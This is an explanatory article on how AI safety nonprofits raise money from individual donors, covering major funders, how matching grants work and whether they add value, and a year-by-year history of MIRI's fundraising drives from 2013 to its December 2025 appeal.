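# Public fundraising drives by AI safety nonprofits aimed at individual donors

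## How AI safety nonprofits are funded and how a public drive works

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing very large harm, including human extinction. It includes technical research, policy work and public advocacy, and nonprofits do much of this work. Some are research institutes that spend several million dollars a year, while others are a handful of volunteers. Few have much to sell, so they depend on gifts. Most of the money comes from institutional funders, meaning foundations and grantmaking bodies whose staff choose the grants.

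Some of these nonprofits also ask the public for donations through drives, which have a stated target and, usually, an end date. Most drives run in "giving season", the weeks from Giving Tuesday (the Tuesday after US Thanksgiving) to 31 December. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on smarter-than-human AI since 2000, ran a drive as early as 2011, when it was called the Singularity Institute. Many donors to these drives come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

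### Who pays

The largest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a platform for small public grants, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving in this area at $409 million over 232 grants, the total from two of Coefficient's fund pages. Coefficient's own count for technical AI safety, security and field-building that year was $351 million, so the total depends on which grants are counted. The $1 billion Coefficient planned to give in 2026 covers catastrophic risks of every kind.

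The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller, but it matters more to public drives because it gives some of its money by matching other donations. It began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million across 88 grants, roughly 86% of it for AI, judging by the grantees' websites. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026, and the main round grew to $63 million. In SFF's "S-Process", several part-time evaluators each estimate how much good every additional dollar, called the marginal dollar, would do at each applicant, and an algorithm turns the estimates into recommended sums.

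Someone with $1,000 to give cannot give it through most of these funders. Coefficient looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors that moved about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, opens its private funds to people giving over $100,000. Pooled funds take smaller sums. The best known, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), gave away $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and its parent organisation replaced it with a new Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. On Manifund, donors can pick a project themselves or give their money to a "regrantor" who picks for them. Donors can also give directly to a nonprofit.

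Manifund gives no total for individual donors and warns that many of its other figures are best guesses. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 works out to about $1.8 million. About 350 people together gave MIRI the same amount in its December 2025 drive, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

Relying on so few funders is risky, as many organisations found in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, launched that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been a second very large funder alongside Open Philanthropy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the fund's team resigned on 10 November, as the exchange was collapsing. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that there were probably "many committed grants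 that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Some grantees never got the money they had counted on. Others had received it and were trying to return it before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). A rough estimate from 2023 put the loss to EA causes as a whole at several hundred million dollars a year, compared with what people had expected.

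Nonprofits that had planned their year around the Future Fund could not count on Open Philanthropy, the remaining large funder, to replace that money. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and EA community-building for what it hoped would be a month. It expected to raise its bar for grants because it had far more applicants and its own capital had shrunk, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. It kept honouring existing commitments, made some urgent grants, and invited stranded grantees to apply, including those who wanted to set their FTX money aside for creditors. It eventually paid $753,162 to help individuals among those grantees change careers, in addition to its grants to organisations.

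### A drive, step by step

A drive starts from a budget. MIRI's December 2025 appeal is a convenient example because MIRI (2025) published its calculations in some detail. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year. Its median projection for 2026 was $8 million, and it projected more than $10 million if it grew quickly.

An organisation's runway is how long it can keep operating on the money it holds. MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million, which would last fifteen months at $8 million a year, so it could have kept operating even if the drive had raised nothing. But MIRI wants two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it set the drive's target at the $6 million shortfall.

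MIRI's funding gap depends heavily on its policy of holding two years of reserves. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a smaller research group that was asking for $400,000, aims for twelve months. Under that policy, MIRI would already have had more than it needed and no gap to announce. Two years is still a reasonable reserve for MIRI, which had not run a drive for six years, had changed its work in the meantime and did not know how many of its past funders would support the new work. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, gave its runway as a date in *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It had money until mid-December 2026 on its baseline budget and wanted $3.9 million more to expand. Appeals like these mainly fund growth and security, so it is useful to ask what the extra staff would do.

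Many drives add a stretch target. MIRI's was $10 million. Together with the $10 million it already had, that would cover two years at $10 million a year, the upper end of its budget.

A matching grant is a large donor's promise to add a set amount for each dollar that others give, up to a cap. SFF offered MIRI a 1:1 match of up to $1.6 million, which left $4.4 million of the $6 million goal to come from other donors.

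A charity that wants a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has to request one. Under SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the applicant chooses the matching rate (the examples run from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar), the amount it hopes to raise, a deadline, and any baseline sum it would rather receive as an ordinary grant. In return, SFF's algorithm scales up the charity's score, using the ratio of the grant's estimated value with outside donations to its estimated value without them. A lower matching rate gives a bigger boost but makes the full sum harder to claim.

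The conditions on donors are loose. The money must arrive between the announcement of the pledge and the deadline, and it cannot come from SFF or its funders. It may come from foundations or rich individuals as well as small donors. A gift promised before the pledge still counts if the transfer happens afterwards. If the charity raises only part of the amount, SFF pays out in part, with a minimum claim of $10,000 a quarter. SFF describes the arrangement as non-binding. Donors may have to do a little paperwork. AI Safety Camp, a training programme with up to $50,000 of SFF matching left to claim by 31 March 2026, needed donors to email a receipt and agree to let SFF contact them.

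A progress bar shows the total while the drive runs. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) included a live one. The bar also counts matching funds, so in MIRI's 2025 drive each donated dollar raised it by two dollars until donors had given $1.6 million and the bar stood at $3.2 million. The remaining $2.8 million of the goal had to come from unmatched donations.

The deadline is usually midnight on 31 December, which is also the last moment for American donors to make a gift they can deduct from that year's taxes. Donations cluster near the deadline. Of the $1.8 million that donors gave MIRI, only $514,853 came before 25 December, and $582,427 came on the 31st alone.

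The last step is counting the donations, which can take months. MIRI's total was just over $1.6 million in January 2026 and $1,802,437 by April, after staff had added cheques posted before the deadline, employers' matches, pledges that had since arrived and grants from donor-advised funds (accounts in which people set money aside for charity and choose the recipient later). With the SFF match, the bar reached $3,402,437, or 56.7% of the target. MIRI's text gives a total $7,000 higher, apparently by mistake. The figure of 350 donors is an estimate, and MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one person.

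### What a match adds to a gift

"Your gift will be doubled" is a claim about what would happen without the gift. Economists have run field experiments on whether matches bring in more donations, but a donor deciding where to give is concerned with where the matcher's money would go if she didn't give. There are three main possibilities.

A matcher may keep whatever donors leave unclaimed. Guy Srinivasan, who put up part of the match for the 2011 summer drive of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), declared that any unclaimed part of his share would go "to partying". He described this in the comments on *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving*, a December 2011 post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and admitted that it felt a bit like extortion. Karnofsky agreed, and argued that nobody has a reason to make such threats if donors refuse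 to be swayed by them.

If donors don't claim the full match, the matcher may give the rest to another cause. Each matched gift then still brings the charity running the drive twice what the donor gave, but another charity gets less, so whether the match is good depends on what the donor thinks of that other charity. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* (jefftk, 2015), by Jeff Kaufman, gives the example of a Good Ventures match for the charity GiveDirectly. Good Ventures would have kept any unclaimed money for a later year and spent it on something it considered about as valuable, so a donor with similar values gained almost nothing from the match. In *GiveWell Donation Matching*, Kaufman later objected to matches that look good only because the matcher would otherwise spend the money badly, since these reward funders for having poor alternatives.

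Finally, the matcher may have planned to give the charity the money anyway and merely agreed to call it a match. Karnofsky called such matches "illusory" and guessed that they were the norm. GiveWell could easily have arranged them with its own large donors but declined because doing so would have felt dishonest.

Suppose a donor, Anna, gives $1,000 to a charity under a 1:1 match. The extra money the charity receives because of her depends on the kind of match and on whether other donors would have used up the matching cap without her.

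| If Anna gives nothing, the matcher's $1,000... | Extra for the charity, cap not reached without her | Extra for the charity, cap reached without her |
|---|---|---|
| stays with the matcher | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| goes to another cause | $2,000 (the other cause loses $1,000) | $1,000 |
| goes to this charity anyway | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The matches in the top two rows are counterfactual, meaning the charity would not have had the money if other donors had not given. If others would have claimed the whole match anyway (the right-hand column), Anna's gift only takes a place that someone else's would have filled. She cannot know before the deadline whether others will fill the cap. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that they won't, a counterfactual match makes her $1,000 worth $1,400 to the charity on average.

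Whether a gift brings in extra matching money can change within a day, as it did in MIRI's drive. According to the final count, donors had given about $1.22 million by the end of 30 December, leaving about $380,000 of the match unclaimed. A gift made the next morning looked as though it would be doubled. By midnight, however, donations had passed the cap, by about $200,000 on the final count, so no single gift smaller than that affected the match.

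The match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) appears real, since MIRI stated that it would receive the grant only if donors matched it. But the terms do not specify where unclaimed money goes. If Tallinn would have given it to another AI safety group in a later round, the match belongs in the middle row, and it gives a donor who rates the two groups equally no extra reason to donate. SFF openly wants to encourage other donors to give more, which makes this what Karnofsky called "influence matching". He disliked it for pulling people away from the charity they would have judged best. Vipul Naik disagreed in a comment on the post, pointing out that the matcher pays a full dollar for each dollar of influence and that the small donor benefits from the matcher's vetting. That seems a fair reply when the matcher has looked into the charity, as SFF's evaluators have.

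A gift can also add less than its face value if it leads another donor to give less to the same organisation, which is called displacement. Kaufman imagined a foundation that finds a charity $5 million short, offers a 1:1 match up to $2.5 million, and quietly plans to cover any remaining shortfall. If small donors give $1 million, the foundation matches it and adds $3 million. If they give $2 million, it matches that and adds $1 million. Either way the charity ends up with $5 million. Anna's $1,000 would bring a match of $1,000 and cut the later top-up by $2,000, so the charity would gain nothing and the foundation would save $1,000. Further gifts add their full value only once small donors have given $2.5 million in total.

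A donor's gift can displace another funder's money even without a matching offer. Any funder that looks at a charity's finances before deciding how much to give may cut its grant after a successful drive, and it rarely announces this. Open Philanthropy was unusually direct about displacement after the FTX collapse. Donors of six figures or more who wanted to help the stranded grantees could contribute to its own rescue effort, or they could ask it to forward applications and fund people themselves. It described the first option as "effectively funging us" ("funging" is the field's slang for displacing another funder's money). Where a large funder has ruled out giving, as Good Ventures later did in some areas, a small donor's gift cannot displace that funder's money.

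## MIRI's yearly drives, 2013 to 2019

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. Under that name it spent years trying to get people to take the dangers of smarter-than-human AI seriously by publishing essays, talking to influential people and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. In the summer of 2013 it told donors that it had moved "from movement-building to research" (MIRI, 2013), and for the rest of the decade its appeals mainly asked for money to find and pay researchers.

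MIRI's research was mathematical. It wanted to work out how a very capable AI system should reason before anyone built one, so that the designers could rely on it to behave as they intended. One problem was how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Another was how a system can reason reliably about computations much like its own, which matters if it can rewrite itself or design a successor. MIRI came to call this programme "Agent Foundations". In 2013 much of the money went on workshops, where mathematicians worked on such problems and MIRI looked for people to hire. By the spring of 2014 it had hired two, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, and by July 2015 Soares was running the institute. MIRI's budget grew from $950,000 in 2014 to $1.65 million in 2015.

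The table lists the drives in order, starting with one that ran into January 2013. The sums raised include matching money. A dash marks a gap in the record, and the figures for 2018 and 2019 are approximate.

| Drive | Target | Raised | Donors | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Dec 2012 to 20 Jan 2013 | $115,000 | $230,000 | – | 1:1 |
| Summer 2013 | $200,000 | $400,000 | about 200 with a few days left | 1:1 from Tallinn, Merritt, Schwall and Andreev |
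| Winter 2013 | $250,000 in matching money | about $400,000 at most | – | Thiel, 1:1, or 3:1 for new large donors |
| Summer 2014 | $200,000 | just over $400,000 | 116 | 1:1 from Tallinn, Evans and Schwall |
| Winter 2014 | $100,000 | just over $200,000 | 83 | 1:1 from Thiel |
| Summer 2015 | five, from $250,000 to $6 million | $631,957 | 263 | none |
| December 2015 | – | $351,298 | 175 | – |
| 16 Sep to 31 Oct 2016 | $750,000, $1 million, $1.25 million | $589,248 | 251 | none |
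| December 2017 | $625,000, $850,000, $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 | $300,000 from three poker players |
| 2018 | – | about $950,000 | about 350 | – |
| 2019 | – | about $600,000 | about 260 | – |

### Matching challenges

In each of its 2013 and 2014 drives, MIRI set its target at the amount that one or more wealthy supporters had pledged to match. It had used the same method in the winter of 2012, when donors met a $115,000 goal in 45 days, according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013).

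Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev pledged $200,000 for MIRI's summer 2013 matching drive. With a few days left, the drive had reached 74% of its target, and about 200 of the 9,860 people on MIRI's mailing list had given. The executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote in *Greetings from the Executive Director* that the drive would reach its target if 21% of the rest gave $25 each. According to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013), the institute announced on Facebook at 8:45 on the last evening that it needed $555 more, and a donor gave exactly that amount eight minutes later.

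Some of the matched donations were not new money. MIRI counted six months of future payments from anyone who promised to keep up a monthly gift, so that regular donors would not miss out. One supporter was already giving $1,000 a month, so $6,000 of the pledge went to matching payments that would presumably have arrived anyway. To get more money doubled, one reader advised monthly donors to take out bank loans, give the whole sum at once and make their monthly payments to the bank instead of MIRI. Others told him that this was terrible advice, and one pointed out that there was a match every six months or so.

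Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, funded the next match alone. He matched most gifts 1:1, up to $250,000 in all, but offered $3 for every dollar from a "new large donor", meaning someone who had given MIRI less than $5,000 in total and now gave at least that much. From someone who had never given to MIRI, a gift of $4,900 would draw $4,900 from Thiel, while a gift of $5,000 would draw $15,000. MIRI explained that donors could reach the threshold with six monthly payments of $834, or with $2,500 if their employer matched the gift.

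Carl Shulman, a researcher in the EA community, raised Thiel's offer in a comment on GiveWell's blog in December 2013. He argued that if a match is meant to attract new donors, its sponsor should want to keep committed supporters from using it up, and that Thiel's version paid for new donors more directly. Thiel's offer seems to have worked. According to MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013), the drive attracted ten new large donors, an "uncommonly high number", and finished three weeks early. MIRI then directed undecided donors to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training nonprofit it had helped start.

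A 3:1 match also runs out sooner. Ten gifts of at least $5,000 would have drawn at least $150,000 from Thiel, leaving at most $100,000 to match other gifts at 1:1. Donors therefore needed to give at most about $150,000 to use up the $250,000, and the drive brought in at most about $400,000. A 1:1 match of the same size would have brought in $500,000 if donors had filled it, though MIRI did not expect to reach the cap without many new large donors.

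The two drives of 2014 went back to plain 1:1 matching. MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014) names Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Schwall as the matchers. The summer drive reached its target with 116 donors. While it was running, the programmer Jed McCaleb launched the cryptocurrency Stellar, and more than 3,000 accounts sent MIRI about 850,000 units. MIRI (2014) left these out of the total because their price was too unstable. In the winter, Thiel promised $150,000 outright and a further $100,000 if others matched it, so MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014) set a target of only $100,000. Donors met it more than three weeks before the deadline.

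### Five targets instead of a match

In July 2015 MIRI gave up matching. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) cites doubts from GiveWell and the EA writer Ben Kuhn about whether matching drives are effective, and adds that most of the institute's large donors were "happy to donate regardless of whether we raise matching funds". MIRI had spent the previous two years telling people that matching could "double your impact". If the remark about large donors was also true of the earlier matchers, most of their matches were what Karnofsky had called illusory. Thiel's offer to new large donors still brought in extra money if it persuaded some of the ten to give, though MIRI's remark suggests that Thiel might have given his own money anyway.

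MIRI also thought that matching drew attention to the dealings between small and large donors and away from what the money would do. It replaced the match with five targets and a plan for each, which MIRI (2015) set out as follows:

- **$250,000:** keep a year's runway and add one to three researchers to the three it had and the two about to start.
- **$500,000:** grow to about ten core researchers and hire one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science.
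- **$1.5 million:** appoint someone to recruit top mathematicians around the world, and make better job offers.
- **$3 million:** run conferences and programming tournaments, improve equipment, and begin to extend the runway.
- **$6 million:** split the researchers into several groups that would attack AI alignment (making an AI's aims fit what people want) from very different angles.

Over the summer MIRI published thirteen posts explaining these plans and the reasoning behind its research. It wrote that the idea was to "let our donors collectively decide how quickly we develop as an organization".

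They chose something between the second and third plans. Soares reported that the drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, making it MIRI's largest so far. On the drive's last day, MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) named new hires, including Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician finishing his doctorate. MIRI had promised about ten core researchers if it met the second target, but in January 2016 it had six working full-time. It still aimed for ten, and now thought that sustaining its growth would take nearly $2 million a year by mid-2017.

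Dropping the match did no visible harm, since the drive raised over 50% more than the previous summer's. The new design wasn't responsible for all of the increase. Supporters who would once have funded the match could now give through the drive itself. AI safety had also become much better known. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for grants on AI safety, $299,310 of which went to MIRI.

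A second drive in December 2015 raised $351,298 from 175 donors, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016). By MIRI's later count, the two drives raised $960,000 of the $1.6 million it took in that year.

### One drive a year, and a shortfall

For 2016 MIRI planned a single drive, from 16 September to 31 October, partly to spend less of the year on fundraising. MIRI (2016) estimated that it had about 14 months' runway. A basic target of $750,000 would let it keep growing with some caution. With $1 million it could make riskier hires, and with $1.25 million it could grow faster than it expected without falling below a year's runway. It told donors that money beyond $1.25 million would hardly affect its plans for 2017.

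The drive opened within three weeks of a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, the first to MIRI from what was becoming the field's largest funder. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI hard to evaluate and had put unusual effort into the review. MIRI sent it five recent papers and results, four of which were written up. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei (the last two later co-founded Anthropic), reviewed those four, with two advisers on each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions on the same four. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

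The reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive, with the clear exception of a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on computer programs that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for making AI safe. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that was then taking over the field. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem of AI safety.

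Open Philanthropy still thought it could justify giving any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top figure would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers and stop giving priority to fundraising. The $500,000 grant was partly a signal that Open Philanthropy saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs. Open Philanthropy gave partly because the review might be wrong, since MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess it. It also credited MIRI with explaining early on why it is hard to give an AI the right values, and hoped the grant would bring more researchers and more kinds of research into the field. Part of the grant was to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had put into the review.

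Soares thought the review had gone wrong partly through miscommunication, and he blamed himself for some of it. He said two of the papers were easy results that MIRI had valued for what they showed about a harder problem. He had warned that outside reviewers probably wouldn't like them. A sceptic in the EA community replied that Dewey had worked with MIRI before and was still unconvinced after 100 hours. The sceptic thought weak research explained this better than poor communication. Open Philanthropy's position was between the two, as it called its doubts about the value of the research "particularly tentative".

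MIRI's appeal presented the grant as good news, describing it as $500,000 to "scale up our research program, with a strong chance of renewal next year". In the version for EA donors, MIRI added that the grant was not a full endorsement. In December it directed people to outside evaluations that favoured giving to MIRI, including those of Dewey and Nick Beckstead, the two Open Philanthropy officers who had investigated the grant, who had listed MIRI among ten reasonably strong options for individual donors. This fits with the small grant, because Open Philanthropy had deliberately left much of MIRI's budget unfunded, and a small donor who was more optimistic about the research could pay for work that the foundation had declined to fund.

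The drive fell about $160,000 short of its basic target, even though gifts in the last week nearly doubled the total. MIRI's best guess, in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to decide. The total looked like that of a summer drive, and preliminary data "weakly" suggested that people who usually gave in winter were holding off. The other possibility was that support was falling. MIRI wanted to give more researchers three-month trials than it could afford, and estimated that another $75,000 a year would pay for roughly one extra trial over the next 18 months.

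Donors closed the gap by 22 December, which fits MIRI's guess. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the winter donors had only been waiting, they would probably have given something like the $351,298 raised the previous December, more than twice the gap. By 22 December the drive and the gifts after it had reached $750,000, against about $983,000 from the two drives of 2015. That comparison understates 2016 because the last days of the year, usually the busiest, were still to come, but giving may still have fallen.

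Open Philanthropy may have caused part of such a fall. Its $500,000 was meant to add to the $1.6 million to $2 million that MIRI expected from everyone else in 2016. By 11 November, everyone else had given $1.23 million. Four days before the drive closed, Soares worried publicly that donors might be leaving Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, or might have taken the review as a signal to give less. The sceptic thought the review was the more likely cause, because a respected funder had examined MIRI closely and published a mixed verdict. That criticism might have reduced donations even without a grant. MIRI's totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations from each other or from late giving.

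### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2017

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI again sooner than it had planned, with $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) gives two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone has proved or refuted them. Second, Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in AI safety, so a larger grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", but it had become more confident that the work had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable.

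MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes the grant as by far the largest MIRI had ever received. The post appeared in November, shortly before the December drive, and said that Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to a note, the foundation usually avoids paying more than half so that other funders stay involved and the organisation stays independent. This mattered to small donors because MIRI still had to raise the other half elsewhere. Such a policy can also gradually match small gifts, because when they increase a charity's budget, the foundation's half increases too. But this grant was fixed at $1.25 million a year, so any such effect would have had to wait for a renewal.

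MIRI had also moved its drive back to December. It set three targets, the highest meant to keep a year and a half of runway even if hiring went faster than planned. That month, three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, partnered with the charity Raising for Effective Giving to match gifts to MIRI and nine other charities. Donors reached MIRI's matching cap of $300,000 within two weeks, and most of the drive's money came in after that, without a match from the players.

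The drive finished at $2,504,625, twice its top target. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that 66% of the money came in cryptocurrency, mainly Bitcoin and Ethereum. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $763,970, or 30% of the total, near the end. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 and Marius van Voorden $59,251, both in cryptocurrency, and the poker players also paid their match in cryptocurrency. Bitcoin reached a record price that December. American donors can also usually deduct the full market value of a coin that has risen in price, without paying tax on the gain.

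Without the cryptocurrency, the drive would have raised about $850,000, almost exactly the middle target and only about $100,000 more than MIRI had collected by late December 2016. Most of the surge therefore came from a handful of people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency. Some of them might have given ordinary money had prices been lower, so the true gap between the two years may be larger or smaller.

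The other gifts were also concentrated. The 42 donors who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 contributed $631,595, and the 75 who gave between $500 and $5,000 contributed $113,556. That leaves roughly 235 donors who gave less than $500 each. They made up two thirds of the donors but together gave at most about $118,000, which is under 5% of the total.

MIRI had sought donations from cryptocurrency holders for years. In its 2013 drive it accepted Bitcoin and Ripple, pointing out that both had recently jumped in value, and at the end of that year it received a large surprise gift from McCaleb. In May 2017 it received $1.01 million in Ethereum. With the December 2017 gifts, its cryptocurrency donations for the year came to about $2.7 million, more than twice the $1.25 million that Open Philanthropy paid it that October.

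### The last drives

MIRI's 2018 drive raised roughly $950,000 and its 2019 drive roughly $600,000. Both raised more than the 2016 drive but far less than the 2017 drive. The drives had become less important to MIRI's finances. They supplied three fifths of its income in 2015, but the 2019 drive covered about a tenth of that year's spending, which was at least $5.4 million.

Large grants made up more of the difference. Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 for a project that paid programmers and other technical people to spend three to six months moving into AI safety. In early 2019 it made a two-year grant through a new committee of staff and outside advisers, which set the size of grants to several of its largest EA grantees. MIRI (2019) announced $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy and $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's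 survival. Open Philanthropy (2019) lists its grant at $2,652,500, which is $540,000 more, possibly because it added to the grant after MIRI's announcement. The 2019 money came in addition to the $3.75 million from 2017, which still had more than a year to run.

MIRI appears to have made no public appeal in 2020. Its December 2025 drive was its first in six years, so the previous one was in 2019. MIRI attributed the gap to generous support in 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy granted it $7,703,750 in 2020, about as much as MIRI spent that year, when its spending was the highest between 2019 and 2024.

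## MIRI's six years without a drive and its return in December 2025

MIRI stopped running drives because a few very large gifts made them unnecessary. The first was a two-year, $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy in early 2020. Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year. MIRI (2020) expected this to cover about 60% of its budget, more than the half that Open Philanthropy had aimed to cover in 2017.

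Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the case for and against MIRI much as before, and that it had set the grant's size by pooling the judgments of a committee. Good Ventures paid $6,243,750 of the grant, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020). The other $1.46 million was due to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had just agreed to fund some of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy later called off the partnership, and other funders paid his share.

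The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had counted on when it estimated its reserves for the 2019 drive. The LTFF added $100,000.

In May 2021 two donors gave MIRI a total of almost $20 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The larger gift came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had given MIRI $1.01 million in Ethereum in 2017. This time the investor gave 3,001 MKR, a cryptocurrency token, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of this each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million starting in 2025. Vitalik Buterin unexpectedly gave the rest, 1,050 units of Ethereum worth $4,378,159.

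These two gifts totaled nearly three times what MIRI raised in all its drives from 2013 to 2019. Both donors had already supported MIRI in 2017, Buterin through that year's December drive. A drive may be worth much more than the amount it raises if it brings in someone who later gives millions, although both donors might have given anyway.

MIRI's yearly costs peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022 as it scaled back its research. The grants and gifts of 2020 and 2021 came to about $28 million, and MIRI spent between $29 million and $34 million from 2020 through 2024. With the reserves it already had, it could go a long time without asking the public for money.

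### From mathematics to a public warning

MIRI scaled back its research for strategic rather than financial reasons. In a late 2024 update for donors, it said it had concluded that research on making AI safe was going far too slowly to prevent disaster, both at MIRI and elsewhere. It also thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It began to wind down its own research programme in late 2020 and 2021, spent the next year or so reconsidering its strategy, and started moving into communications and governance in 2023.

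A MIRI staff member, speaking only for themselves, later described a research push in 2020 and 2021 as an ambitious project with many people, built around one speculative idea. They thought it was the right bet but that it produced essentially nothing.

By the end of 2025, one of MIRI's two main teams was communications, which had about seven full-time staff, including Nate Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The team's main project that year was Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, but producing and promoting it cost MIRI far more than it brought in.

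The governance team worked on how governments could stop the race to superintelligence. It studied whether anyone could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs, and it drafted an international agreement to halt development. It also answered government consultations and took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI. MIRI continued to do a small amount of technical alignment research.

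MIRI's earlier donors had mostly paid for mathematical research, and it didn't know how many of them would pay for books and treaty drafts. It also saw reasons for optimism, since the risk of human extinction from AI was getting far more attention than in 2019, and its new case for support was simpler and less technical than the old one.

### The drive that MIRI dropped in 2024

MIRI had planned to test this with a drive at the end of 2024, but dropped the plan because it had more money than it expected. Its spending for the year was on track to reach $5.6 million, below its forecast, and the stocks and bonds that held most of its reserves had done well. It expected to finish the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, which was just above its minimum. About a third of that was presumably the last part of the anonymous gift, which MIRI could not use until January.

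MIRI published the update with a donation link instead of running a drive. It told readers that it did not urgently need funds but would treat donations, and even messages of interest, as an early sign of how easily it could raise money for the new strategy.

The first substantial criticism was that the update barely described what MIRI had done that year, leaving it unclear why donors should choose it over other groups working on AI risk. A member of the communications team agreed that the post was light on details and said most of the year had gone into hiring, training and long projects not yet ready to announce. They added that donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper call for funds the following year. This was fair to donors, but it undermined the test, because if sympathetic readers waited, MIRI would learn little about their support from the gifts it received.

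A year later the same rule about reserves led to a drive:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spending that year | $5.6 million | $7.1 million |
| Expected reserves | $16 million | $10 million |
| Forecast budget for the next year | $6.5 million to $7 million | $8 million (median), over $10 million at the top |
| How long the reserves would last | just over two years | fifteen months |
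| Appeal | an update with a donation link | a drive for $6 million |

MIRI's reserves fell by $6 million in a year when it spent $7.1 million, so it must have received only about $1 million from gifts and investments. The $6 million target was the amount MIRI still needed to cover two years at the median budget. About $4.2 million of that would bring reserves up to $14.2 million, enough for two years at the 2025 rate of spending, and the other $1.8 million was for growth.

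MIRI divided the $8 million into about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which included most of its governance work. The budget included between $600,000 and $1 million for new staff. MIRI wanted to hire people to follow AI news and coordinate responses, measure which arguments persuade the public, and maintain relations with allies and journalists. It did not yet know whether it would hire one or two people for communications or many more, and said this depended partly on funding.

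### SFF's matching grant

The matching award was exactly $1,607,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). MIRI's rounded figure omits $7,000 of this, which explains why its recap has a second, higher total. Only the lower total, $3,402,437 or 56.7% of the target, matches the amounts MIRI published.

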